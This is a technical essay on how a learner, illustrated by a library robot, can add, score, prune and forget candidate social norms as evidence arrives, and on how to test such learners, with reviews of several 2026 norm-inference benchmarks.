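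The option to continue suits a norm learner well, since relevant evidence for a candidate about exams may take months to arrive. Yao and colleagues treat an undecided comparison as a missed opportunity rather than an error, but a robot that fails to adopt N2 will phone from the desk and annoy people. The robot should therefore obey an undecided candidate if doing so is little trouble. It can phone from the lobby after one or two lobby calls, long before it has good evidence that it must.

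### Norms that share the credit

Chance doesn't explain most of the false norms in published experiments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner adopted a norm only after its odds had risen 361-fold. With 68 candidates, chance would produce at most about 0.2 false norms on average, but the learner adopted nine or more.

Overlap between candidates accounts for some of the rest. Lobby calls fit N1, N2 and a third candidate, "no calls at the desk". If the robot scores each candidate separately against "no norm", nine lobby calls in a row take all three scores past a threshold of 20, although the library has only one norm.

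This does no harm until the library drops N2 and the robot notices. The robot may then keep the two smaller bans, which together restrict it to the lobby just as N2 did.

**Joint scoring** compares sets of norms instead of single norms. Adding N1 to a set that contains N2 doesn't change the predictions, so N1 gets no credit for calls that N2 already explains. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan believe their learner adopted overlapping norms because it didn't do this. But the pair of smaller bans predicts exactly the same calls as N2, so only the priors can separate them. If each norm has a prior of 1 in 15 and the prior of a set is the product of its members' priors, N2 alone is 15 times as probable as the pair.

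A long list of candidate norms forms too many sets to score them all, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest scoring norms individually, then combining those scores into scores for sets. Cranefield and colleagues similarly propose finding the norms with the highest individual odds before deciding which sets to consider. A shortlist of ten norms forms only 1,024 sets, which a computer can easily score after every call.

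A shortlist can leave out norms that make sense only in combination. For example, a permission to phone from the desk in the evening explains nothing without a ban for it to override. Cranefield and Dhiman avoid this problem by letting a single expression contain an obligation or prohibition together with its exception, so their search scores both at once.

The robot can also score each new candidate against the norms it has already adopted. A lobby call multiplies the odds of N2 by 1.93 relative to N1, compared with 2.8 relative to "no norm". N2 then needs six lobby calls instead of four to reach a threshold of 40, but its score reflects only what N1 doesn't explain. Ville's inequality still applies, with N1 in place of "no norm". After adopting N2, the robot should check whether removing N1 would change any prediction. In this example it wouldn't, so the robot can remove N1.

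**Merging** replaces several candidates with one. This is easy when the candidates are the same norm in different words, but takes more care when they are only similar, as with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's 21 cleaning obligations. A learner could merge these into three, one for each role, and treat the trigger level as an unknown with seven possible values. The merged norm's multiplier is the average of the seven original multipliers, so it is at least a seventh of the largest. In the library, two lobby calls are enough to provide evidence worth a factor of seven.

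Keeping the original wordings with the merged norm is safer, because the robot can separate them again if a new situation shows that they differ.

### Pruning without losing rare norms

A list that only grows will eventually become too slow to score, so the learner has to remove some candidates. Removing those with the lowest weights is simple, but it tends to remove norms that rarely apply.

Suppose the robot can tell when an exam is taking place, and it admits the norm "no calls from the desk during exams" at odds of 0.05 during an ordinary week. Its odds stay at 0.05. After six lobby calls, N2 may have odds of 24 and N1 odds of 4.6, which leaves the exam norm with less than 0.2% of the total weight. It looks like the worst candidate on the list even though no observation has counted against it.

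A better rule is to remove a candidate only when its own multiplier has fallen far, for example to 1/100. Ville's inequality also implies that if the candidate is the norm in force and the robot's model is right, the chance that its multiplier ever falls that low is at most 1%. The exam norm's multiplier would stay at 1 until the next exam.

The 1% depends heavily on the assumed non-compliance rate. Suppose N2 is in force but half of callers ignore it, while the robot assumes that 10% do. Only two-thirds of calls then come from the lobby. The odds of N2 fall by about 8% with a typical call, so the robot will eventually remove a real norm. It should re-estimate non-compliance before pruning.

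Systems that use a fixed number of weighted hypotheses prune whenever they resample. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep ten hypotheses, each written in plain language, and use a language model to make predictions from them. The system resamples when the weights become too concentrated, which it measures by the effective sample size,

1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

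The effective sample size is 10 when all ten weights are equal and 1 when one hypothesis holds all the weight. The system resamples when it falls below 5. For example, if one hypothesis holds 40% of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 5. If the system resampled at about that point, each of the nine would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being dropped. A norm learner could exempt candidates that haven't had a fair test from resampling, or move them to an archive instead of deleting them.

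Rewriting a norm can also lose it, because the new version replaces the old one. In one task, Zhang and colleagues' system had to discover that a list of four numbers belonged to a class if its digits added up to an even number. A second version of the system, without resampling, compares each rewritten hypothesis with the original on a batch of examples and usually rejects it if it does worse. Accuracy was 97.2% with this check and 75.0% without it. The comparison used three runs on small artificial tasks, but a learner that asks a language model to improve N2 should likewise keep N2 until the new wording has done at least as well.

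### What a late candidate costs in accuracy

New candidates also affect the robot's predictions. If the robot gives a useless candidate 10% of the weight, a tenth of its next prediction comes from that candidate. The damage from even a long series of bad suggestions has a simple limit.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) studies a forecaster that combines predictions from a set of "experts" and may gain new ones at any time. In the library, the candidate norms are the experts, and the robot averages their predictions using their weights. Its logarithmic loss on a call is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the robot gave to the place where the call happened. The less the robot expected a call there, the larger the loss.

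Suppose N2 enters with a share *v* of the weight and no other candidate arrives later. The probability that the robot gives to any series of later calls is a weighted average over its candidates, so

p(later calls | robot) ≥ *v* × p(later calls | N2).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

loss of robot ≤ loss of N2 + ln(1/*v*).

If N2 enters with a 10% share, the robot's total extra loss is therefore at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however many calls follow. A robot that knew only N1 would lose that much, compared with N2, in three or four lobby calls, and its extra loss would keep growing.

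Later arrivals dilute N2's share. A newcomer that takes 10% leaves N2 with nine-tenths of what it had, which raises the limit by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Ten useless newcomers would raise it by only about 1.05. Mourtada and Maillard give the general formula. If candidate *i* enters with weight πᵢ, which need not add up to 1 with the other weights, the extra loss from its entry onwards is at most

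ln[(sum of the entry weights of all candidates so far) ÷ πᵢ].

With equal entry weights, this is the logarithm of the list's length, which is 3.9 for 50 candidates and 7.6 for 1,932. Under the logarithmic loss, their method credits each new candidate with the learner's past performance, as Sterkenburg and de Heide do. The computation per observation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates on the list.

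The entry weights can also be larger for early candidates than for late ones. If candidates that enter at call τ share a total weight of 1/τ, the learner's extra loss relative to a candidate that enters alone at call 100 is at most 6.9 by call 10,000, however many others arrive afterwards. With equal weights and a new candidate after every call, the limit would be 9.2. But if only 200 candidates arrived in that time, equal weights would be better, with a limit of 5.3.

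Candidates made by editing existing norms, such as N2 with an evening exception, may allow another kind of limit. Mourtada and Maillard describe earlier work by Gofer and colleagues on experts that split into several versions. The limit in that earlier work depends on how many experts have ever been in the lead, so versions that never led would not add to it. Mourtada and Maillard's own method doesn't assume that new candidates are related to existing ones.

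These limits hold for any series of calls, even if the robot's model of ordinary behaviour is wrong. In return, they promise much less than finding the true norms:

- They compare the robot with the candidates on its list, so they are no help if every candidate predicts badly.
- They concern predictions only. A robot that mistakes a habit for a norm can predict calls perfectly.
- They start when the candidate enters, so they don't make up for mistakes the robot made while N2 was missing.
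- They compare the robot with one candidate at a time. If several norms hold at once, a set of norms must itself be on the list as a candidate.

### Old evidence and changed norms

A learner that remembers everything can be too stable. In the earlier example, the library switched from N1 to N2 after 40 calls, and N2 then needed 62 lobby calls in a row to overtake N1. If the first phase had lasted 1,000 calls, N2 would have needed 1,532.

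The learner has several ways to reduce the influence of old calls:

- **Forgetting.** Before each update, the robot shrinks the logarithm of every candidate's odds by a fixed percentage, such as 10%.
- **A rolling buffer.** The robot scores all candidates on only the most recent calls, for example the last 40.
- **Sharing.** After each call, the robot takes a small part of the total weight and redistributes it among all the candidates, so none of them falls too far behind. Mourtada and Maillard take a fraction 1/*t* at step *t*.

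The table shows how many lobby calls in a row N2 would need after the switch. For sharing, the list contains N1, N2 and "no norm" with equal entry weights.

| Treatment of old evidence | Switch after 40 calls | Switch after 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 62 | 1,532 |
| Use the last 40 calls | 25 or 26 | 25 or 26 |
| Forget 10% per call | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Share a fraction 1/*t* of the weight | 7 | 12 |

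Sharing reacts quickly to a change of norm and discards little evidence while the norm is stable. Over *T* calls, its extra logarithmic loss is at most ln *T*, plus a term for each change of norm that grows with the logarithm of the time. Mourtada and Maillard also have a version for forecasters that keep returning to a few good experts. It would suit a library with one set of rules in term time and another in the holidays.

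All the faster methods can respond to chance as if the norm had changed. When N1 is in force, a run of ten lobby calls occurs about once in 2,800 calls, and with 10% forgetting, such a run would usually put N2 ahead. Imperfect runs with the same effect are more common.

Forgetting also limits how much evidence a norm can collect. At a forgetting rate of 10% per call, the robot effectively remembers about ten calls. If N1 is in force, its odds would stay around 17 times their starting value, and even an endless run of compliant calls could raise them only about 41-fold. N1 would therefore have great difficulty passing the threshold of 40 for a first candidate, and it could never pass the threshold of 2,200 for a tenth. At 2% per call, the robot effectively remembers about 50 calls, and N1's odds would typically exceed a million times their starting value. The robot should therefore choose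 the forgetting rate and the adoption threshold together.

Forgetting affects rare norms most. If the robot forgets 10% of its evidence at each call, and 200 ordinary calls separate two exams, it keeps practically nothing of what it learned at the first exam. It would be better for the evidence about a norm to fade only when the robot sees a situation to which that norm applies.

### Buffers and stored examples

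Zhang and colleagues use a buffer for the opposite purpose, to make their system forget less. The system processes data in batches of ten. A hypothesis may fit one batch perfectly and earlier ones poorly, so weights based only on the latest batch would fluctuate. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the weights from the last 40 examples, which takes somewhat more computation. The rules in their tasks didn't change, so they didn't test how well the buffer works when rules change.

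A buffer of recent calls can easily miss an uncommon context. If 5% of calls happen in the evening, there is a 13% chance that the last 40 include none, and the robot would then have no evidence for an evening exception. It could reserve places for each context and keep, say, the last five evening calls and the last five calls during exams, however old they are. The robot could then use these calls to check whether a proposed norm still fits situations it hasn't seen lately.

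Stored examples can also preserve a mistake. If the library abolishes its exam rule, the old exam calls will still count as evidence for it. The robot should therefore store the date of each example and give old ones less weight once newer examples from the same context contradict them.

### Keeping a norm or following a change

Forgetting discards evidence even when nothing has changed. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) brings together methods for handling gradual and sudden change. Some track the "run length", the number of observations since the last sudden change, and return the learner to its starting beliefs when a new change seems likely. A norm learner could similarly keep two scores for each norm, one from the whole record and one only from observations since a suspected change. This would double the number of scores, but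 the learner could go back to the full record if nothing had changed.

Odd observations are easy to mistake for sudden changes. In one of Duran-Martin's experiments, on data with occasional extreme values, a standard method divided the record into too many periods. A version that gave less weight to extreme values avoided this. In the library, a group of tourists phoning from the reading room could likewise make a robot wrongly detect a change. A robot that reset its beliefs after every such group would never collect enough evidence for N1.

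If the surprising calls cluster in one context, as the evening calls did earlier, they suggest an exception. If they come from contexts where the old norm had predicted behavior well, the norm itself has probably changed. A notice or a librarian's correction would show the robot which is true much faster than either pattern.

A traffic simulation suggests that existing learning can make a change easier to follow. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, simulated vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. When a vehicle met a possible collision that none of its norms covered, it added a neutral entry, "may go", for that situation. Experience then turned the entry into "must go" or "must not go". After each encounter, the vehicle updated the value of the action it had taken:

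new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × latest reward.

After ten updates, only about 11% of the original value remained. Vehicles also passed their experience on to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

In an experiment by Mashayekhi and colleagues, north-south traffic was at first 30% heavier than east-west traffic, and after about 25,000 time steps the east-west vehicles had learned to stop for it. At step 44,000 the researchers reversed the traffic, and within about 6,000 steps the east-west vehicles had the right of way. Because the new traffic mirrored the old, learning from scratch would presumably have taken another 25,000 steps. The researchers attribute the faster adaptation to the norms the vehicles had already developed. One likely reason is that the relevant entries were already on the vehicles' lists and only the values had to change.

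The result doesn't transfer directly to the library robot. The vehicles created their own norms and received a reward or penalty at every encounter, while the robot has to discover what other people require, often from behaviour alone. The vehicles also tested their norms constantly, so forgetting a norm quickly was much less risky than it would be for a rule about fire alarms.

The researchers also wanted vehicles to give way to others that had waited much longer, but they introduced this second kind of learning only after the right-of-way norms had settled. They warn that the system might otherwise never have become stable. A similar precaution seems useful for a growing list. A norm learner could avoid changing its list, its non-compliance rate and its forgetting rate all at once, since it would be hard to tell which change had caused an improvement or a new mistake.

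### Choosing the settings

The best settings depend on how often the community changes its norms and how much harm a false or missing norm would do. The table lists the main effects of loosening each setting.

| Setting, loosened | What improves | What worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the tenth candidate's threshold from 2,200 to 40 | N2 passes after four lobby calls instead of eight | The chance of a false pass may be as high as 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 2,200 |
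| Limit the share of false norms instead of the chance of any | Late candidates have a better chance of adoption | Some adopted norms will probably be false |
| Score pairs of norms as well as single ones | Overlapping norms share less credit | 68 candidates add 2,278 pairs to score |
| Merge similar norms as well as identical ones | The list is shorter and counts less evidence twice | The robot may overlook a difference that matters only in rare situations |
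| Prune when a multiplier falls to 1/10 instead of 1/100 | The list stays shorter | The chance of losing a real norm may be as high as 10% instead of 1% |
| Give newcomers 10% of the weight instead of 1% | A good newcomer costs at most 2.3 in extra loss instead of 4.6 | A useless one costs up to 0.105 instead of 0.010 |
| Forget 10% per call instead of 2% | The robot follows changes sooner | Chance runs mislead it more often, and rare norms fade |
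| Shorten the buffer from 40 calls to 20 | Old norms lose their influence sooner | The chance of having no evening calls to check rises from 13% to 36% |

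## Testing a learner whose list of norms grows

Designers can choose such settings only by testing the learner. A test has to show whether adding norms to the robot's list improves its behavior, and what drawbacks the additions have. A robot can behave perfectly without learning the true norms word for word, so the simplest test, which compares the wording of the learned and true norms, can wrongly fail it.

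### Scoring behaviour instead of wording

Suppose the library's true norm is N2, "calls only in the lobby". For phone calls, behavioural precision and recall are:

precision = calls that both allow ÷ calls that the robot's norms allow

recall = calls that both allow ÷ calls that the true norm allows.

The table gives the scores of five robots that have learned different norms. Each robot phones equally often from every place its norms allow.

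| What the robot has learned | Places it allows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only in the lobby | Lobby | 100% | 100% |
| No calls in the reading room; no calls at the desk | Lobby | 100% | 100% |
| Calls only at the desk | Desk | 0% | 0% |
| No calls in the reading room | Desk, lobby | 50% | 100% |
| Nothing | All three | 33% | 100% |

Together, the two separate bans allow exactly the same calls as N2, although they are worded differently and N2 is a single norm. "Calls only at the desk" differs from N2 in little more than the name of the place, but a robot that follows it breaks the true norm with every call. A robot that has learned nothing still has a precision of 33%, so a tester should report that figure alongside the learner's precision.

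Norms that are equivalent in one setting may differ in another. If the library opens its roof terrace, the precision of the two bans falls to 50%, because only N2 forbids calls there. Recall can fall too. In Cranefield and colleagues' example, the traveller must pass through *b* or *c*. If the true norm forbids *b* and someone builds a third route through *e*, a learner that believes the norm requires *c* has a recall of only 50%. Testers should therefore also score the robot in places where it hasn't been before.

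The tester needs separate scores for each context, especially the rare ones, because an average can hide a missing norm. Suppose a library always bans calls in the reading room and bans calls from the desk during exams, which take place 10% of the time. A robot that has learned only the reading room norm, and splits its calls evenly between the desk and the lobby, has a precision of 95% overall but only 50% during exams.

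A test also has to check that the robot gets something done, because a robot that never phones can't break a rule about phone calls. In NormGym, Li and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the newcomer finishes its task without a violation. They also arrange each test so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, which means a planner that ignores the norm finishes every task but never succeeds. This is useful because a robot can easily obey some norms by accident, such as the one about red blocks in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*.

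### Withholding a norm

To test whether a learner can add a norm, the tester can leave one off its starting list. Suppose a simulated library has 1,000 phone calls. The learner starts with two candidates on its list, N1 ("no calls in the reading room") and "no norm". Visitors follow N1 for the first 500 calls and then switch to N2, which isn't on the list. N2 also forbids calls in the reading room, so if the learner starts phoning from there after the switch, it has lost a rule that still applies.

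The tester can make the task harder by withholding more from the learner. If the grammar lacks the construction "calls only in", the learner has to extend its norm language or combine two bans. If the learner has no word for the lobby, it has to extend its vocabulary too. A familiar norm is hard to withhold from a language model, which has probably read about people taking calls in the lobby. This is a good reason to use arbitrary norms, as Li and colleagues do.

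The test also needs control runs in which no norm is missing. In the simplest kind, N1 governs all 1,000 calls. A harder kind changes people's habits at call 501 without changing the norm. For example, phone reception improves in the lobby, and 80% of visitors start calling from there. A learner that tracks only where people phone will probably fail this control, because N2 would typically pass an adoption threshold of 40 after about ten calls. For the test to be fair, the simulation should include evidence of disapproval, such as librarians who scold people for breaking N1 but ignore people who phone from the desk.

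The tester should measure four things.

**Time to discovery** is the number of observations between the norm's introduction and the learner's adoption of that norm or an equivalent. Recording when the learner raises the alarm, proposes the norm, admits it and adopts it helps to locate delays. With the earlier trigger of six lobby calls in a row, the first search would start about eight calls after the switch. If the search found N2 immediately and scored it only on later calls, N2 would need at least four more calls to reach a threshold of 40. A discovery time of about a dozen calls would therefore be good, while 100 would mean that some step was slow.

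The results must include runs that never find the norm. If six runs in ten find N2 after 20 calls and the other four never do, an average discovery time of 20 calls is misleading. The tester can instead report the share of runs that found the norm within 20, 100 and 500 calls. For a norm that rarely applies, the number of relevant observations matters more than the total number. A robot that learns an exam norm after 3,000 calls may have seen only a dozen calls during exams.

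**False admissions** are candidates that the learner adds to its list although they match no norm in force. The tester should count them separately from false adoptions, because a useless candidate on the list mostly wastes computation, while a false norm that the robot obeys changes its behaviour. If the learner adopts no false norm in 20 control runs, the true rate of false adoptions could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 control runs without a false adoption.

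**Accuracy on earlier norms** shows whether an addition has disrupted what the robot had already learned. Just before each admission, the tester pauses learning and gives the robot a fixed set of situations governed by the older norms. The tester repeats the same situations just after the admission and again 50 calls later, since damage may appear only as the new candidate gains weight. Some of the situations should involve unrelated norms, such as norms about food. Running the same checks at the same times in the control runs shows how much accuracy varies anyway.

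**Computing resources** include time, memory and any queries to a language model. Time in seconds depends on the computer, so the tester should also count how often the learner scores a candidate on an observation. Scoring 50 candidates once on each of 1,000 calls takes 50,000 scoring steps. Scoring one new candidate on 500 stored calls adds 500. If the learner rescored all 50 candidates on the whole record after every call, it would need about 25 million steps.

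### What to compare the learner with

These measurements need at least three baselines:

- **A fixed list without N2** shows what happens if the learner can't grow. After the switch, its precision stays at 50%.
- **A fixed list with N2** shows how quickly the same evidence would teach the norm if the designers had thought of it.
- **A learner that rescans everything** searches its whole norm language, or as much of it as is practical, on the full record after every call. It shows how much accuracy the growing learner gives up to save computation.

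All the learners must treat old evidence the same way. If the fixed-list learner never forgets, N2 will need about 766 lobby calls in a row to overtake N1, and only 500 calls remain. A growing learner that scored N2 only on new calls would easily beat the fixed-list learner, but only because it ignored the old evidence.

If all the learners are treated equally, the two fixed-list baselines can be used to measure how much growth helps. Suppose the growing learner takes 100 calls to adopt N2, and the fixed-list learner that already has N2 takes ten. Over the 500 calls after the switch, the growing learner averages 90% precision and the fixed-list learner with N2 averages 99%, compared with 50% for the one without N2. Growth has then closed 40 of the 49 percentage points between the two fixed-list learners, or about 82% of the gap.

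### Hidden norms in group chats

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models can work out a hidden norm. Each only partly tested how a learner handles a growing list of norms.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested models on 38 invented group chats. In each chat, the members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", or never apologising for an obvious mistake. The model read 20 to 34 messages, including two or three that demonstrated the norm, and then replied to the last message. While building the test, the researchers dropped any chat where a language model's reply to the last message followed the norm even without the demonstrations.

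The study tested eight models with four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for the next message, and another added that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm. Each model replied three times to each chat, and passed if at least two of the replies complied.

| Model | Passed with the ordinary prompt | Passed when told there might be a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
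| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The hint works like an alarm that the experimenter raises for the model. With the hint, Gemini passed 18 of the 24 chats it had failed without it, and still passed all the others. It could evidently infer most of the norms in those 24 chats, but without the hint it either didn't check for them or didn't treat them as applying to its own reply. The hint made little difference for GPT-5.5, so failing to notice that there was a norm can't have been its only problem.

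With only 38 chats, small differences between models mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies, and another Gemini model had helped select the chats. When the researchers checked 100 judgments by hand, they agreed with 85, and the judge was stricter than they were. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave the same overall pattern.

LoSoNA tests only inference from context. The model gets one reply, nobody reacts to it, and the model has no list of norms to extend or protect.

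### Newcomers in a simulated community

NormGym gives a newcomer much more time: 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents. The newcomer sees a red cross on anyone who breaks the norm, and can update its written statement of the norm after every step. Li and colleagues then freeze the statement and test the newcomer in the café and in a place it hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. The 50 norms are about where agents may go, how they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats and doors.

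| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Task completion in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The human figures cover 25 of the norms and use the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the tasks but not how well a typical person does. The two strongest models succeeded only slightly less often in new places, which suggests that they had learned more than a route through the café.

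To find out which events the models learned from, Li and colleagues had another language model rate how closely each written statement matched the true norm. The statements improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although violations still provided evidence after that. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

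The researchers trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

The final statements also contained many rules that the community didn't have. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's statements, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated its instructions. For a queueing norm, for example, the model described the queue correctly but added rules about which areas to avoid and how to leave. These extra rules don't necessarily lower the success rate, because a newcomer can avoid a harmless area and still finish its task. Behavioural recall would reveal them, but NormGym doesn't measure it.

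NormGym tests whether a model can find a norm that nobody gave it. But each community has one norm that stays the same throughout, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the test can't show whether learning a new norm damages the model's knowledge of an older one. Introducing a second norm at step 100 and then testing both would make it a test of learning a growing list of norms.

### Revising a stated norm

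Wynn and colleagues come a little closer to testing growth in *Reading the Room*. Their newcomer, a small Gemma model, joined two GPT-5 Nano agents to discuss 50 exam questions, with three rounds of debate on each. There were 48 possible norms. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the debates went on.

The researchers compared four components that edit the newcomer's messages to fit the group. Three write down a norm and then apply it. The fourth, called Direct Edit, makes the message resemble the group's without stating a norm. Direct Edit did best, with an average of 61% of messages following the norm. A component that inferred a norm in words and then applied it reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. Mistakes in the stated norm probably carried over into the edits.

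Compliance also varied with the kind of norm. Messages complied 61% of the time when the norm required only a small insertion, such as an emoji, but 17% of the time when it required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice. A learner may therefore know a norm and still fail to follow it, so a tester should check the norm it states as well as the messages it writes.

The components that followed norms best also copied more of the other agents' personal habits, and stating the norm more accurately didn't prevent this. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit would leave less room for anything else. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in these components, both the newcomer's exam accuracy and its compliance fell by more than half.

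The components that state a norm generate and revise it during the run, which is an important part of growth. But each works from one guess at a time, the true norm never changes, and the newcomer has no earlier norms to preserve. The study therefore tests whether a learner can revise one hypothesis, but not whether it can add norms to a list.

### Good behaviour for other reasons

Direct Edit shows that a system can follow a norm without identifying it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) examines the same problem in groups of language-model agents that develop their own norms. The agents in a group may all cooperate because they share a belief that one ought to, because they are copying each other, or because cooperating benefits them.

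In their experiment, 12 agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. Each agent received ten tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. An agent therefore got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed, although the group gained overall. After each round, the researchers privately asked the agents what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable.

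By the last three rounds, the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. An agent whose contribution differed from the amount it considered acceptable tended to move towards that amount in the next round. Neither pattern would have been visible from the contributions alone.

Asking the questions also changed behaviour. Average contributions rose by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens in the four models tested, which saw their own earlier answers when choosing what to contribute. A tester should therefore question a copy of the learner, so that the answers can't affect the original. Even then, the answers depend on the prompt and may not reflect what drives the model's choices. With an odds learner, the tester can read the scores instead.

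The library robot could behave well for similar reasons. If N2 is in force and the robot phones from wherever the last visitor did, its precision is about 93%, because that is the share of calls that come from the lobby. The tester can expose the copying by sending in a group of tourists who phone from the reading room while librarians scold them. A robot that has learned N2 should stay in the lobby, while the copier will follow the tourists. The tester can also ask the robot which calls the librarians would object to. A robot that prefers the lobby only for its phone reception would have no reason to expect them to object to a call from the desk.

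Muralidharan and colleagues caused a similar disruption by replacing four of the 12 agents with newcomers who thought half the usual contribution was acceptable. They then observed the group for five more rounds. The difference between the newcomers and the rest almost disappeared when the newcomers arrived after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when they arrived after only ten. A tester could likewise disrupt the library soon after the robot adopts N2 and again much later, to see whether the norm has become more secure.

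### Signs of failure

The table lists signs that a tester should look for in the withheld-norm test and its controls, with the most likely causes.

| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Precision stays at 50% after the switch and the robot never starts a search | The alarm is too strict, or it measures the wrong thing |
| The robot searches but never proposes N2 or an equivalent | The norm language can't express N2, or the search rarely reaches it |
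| The robot proposes N2 but never adopts it | N2's starting weight is too low, the threshold is too high, or the assumed non-compliance rate is wrong |
| The robot adopts false norms in control runs more often than its threshold should allow | It counted the same evidence twice, or its model of ordinary behaviour is wrong |
| The robot adopts N2 when only the phone reception has changed | It mistakes habits for norms |
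| The robot obeys an earlier norm less often after an admission | The new candidate took too much weight, or the learner pruned a norm that it still needed |
| Recall falls with each admission while precision stays high | The robot is collecting needless restrictions |
| The robot does well in the library where it learned but badly in another with the same norms | It has tied the norm to an accidental feature of the first library |
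| Each new call takes longer to process than the last | The learner isn't merging or pruning enough, or it rescans too much of its record |

A sign may have several causes, and the tester can tell them apart by carrying out one step for the learner. If the robot never adopts N2, the tester can start a search by hand and, if that doesn't help, put N2 on the list. If the robot then adopts N2, it was failing to generate the norm, and if it still doesn't, the problem is in weighting or scoring. If the robot phones from the desk even after the tester tells it that N2 is in force, the fault is in how it acts on norms.
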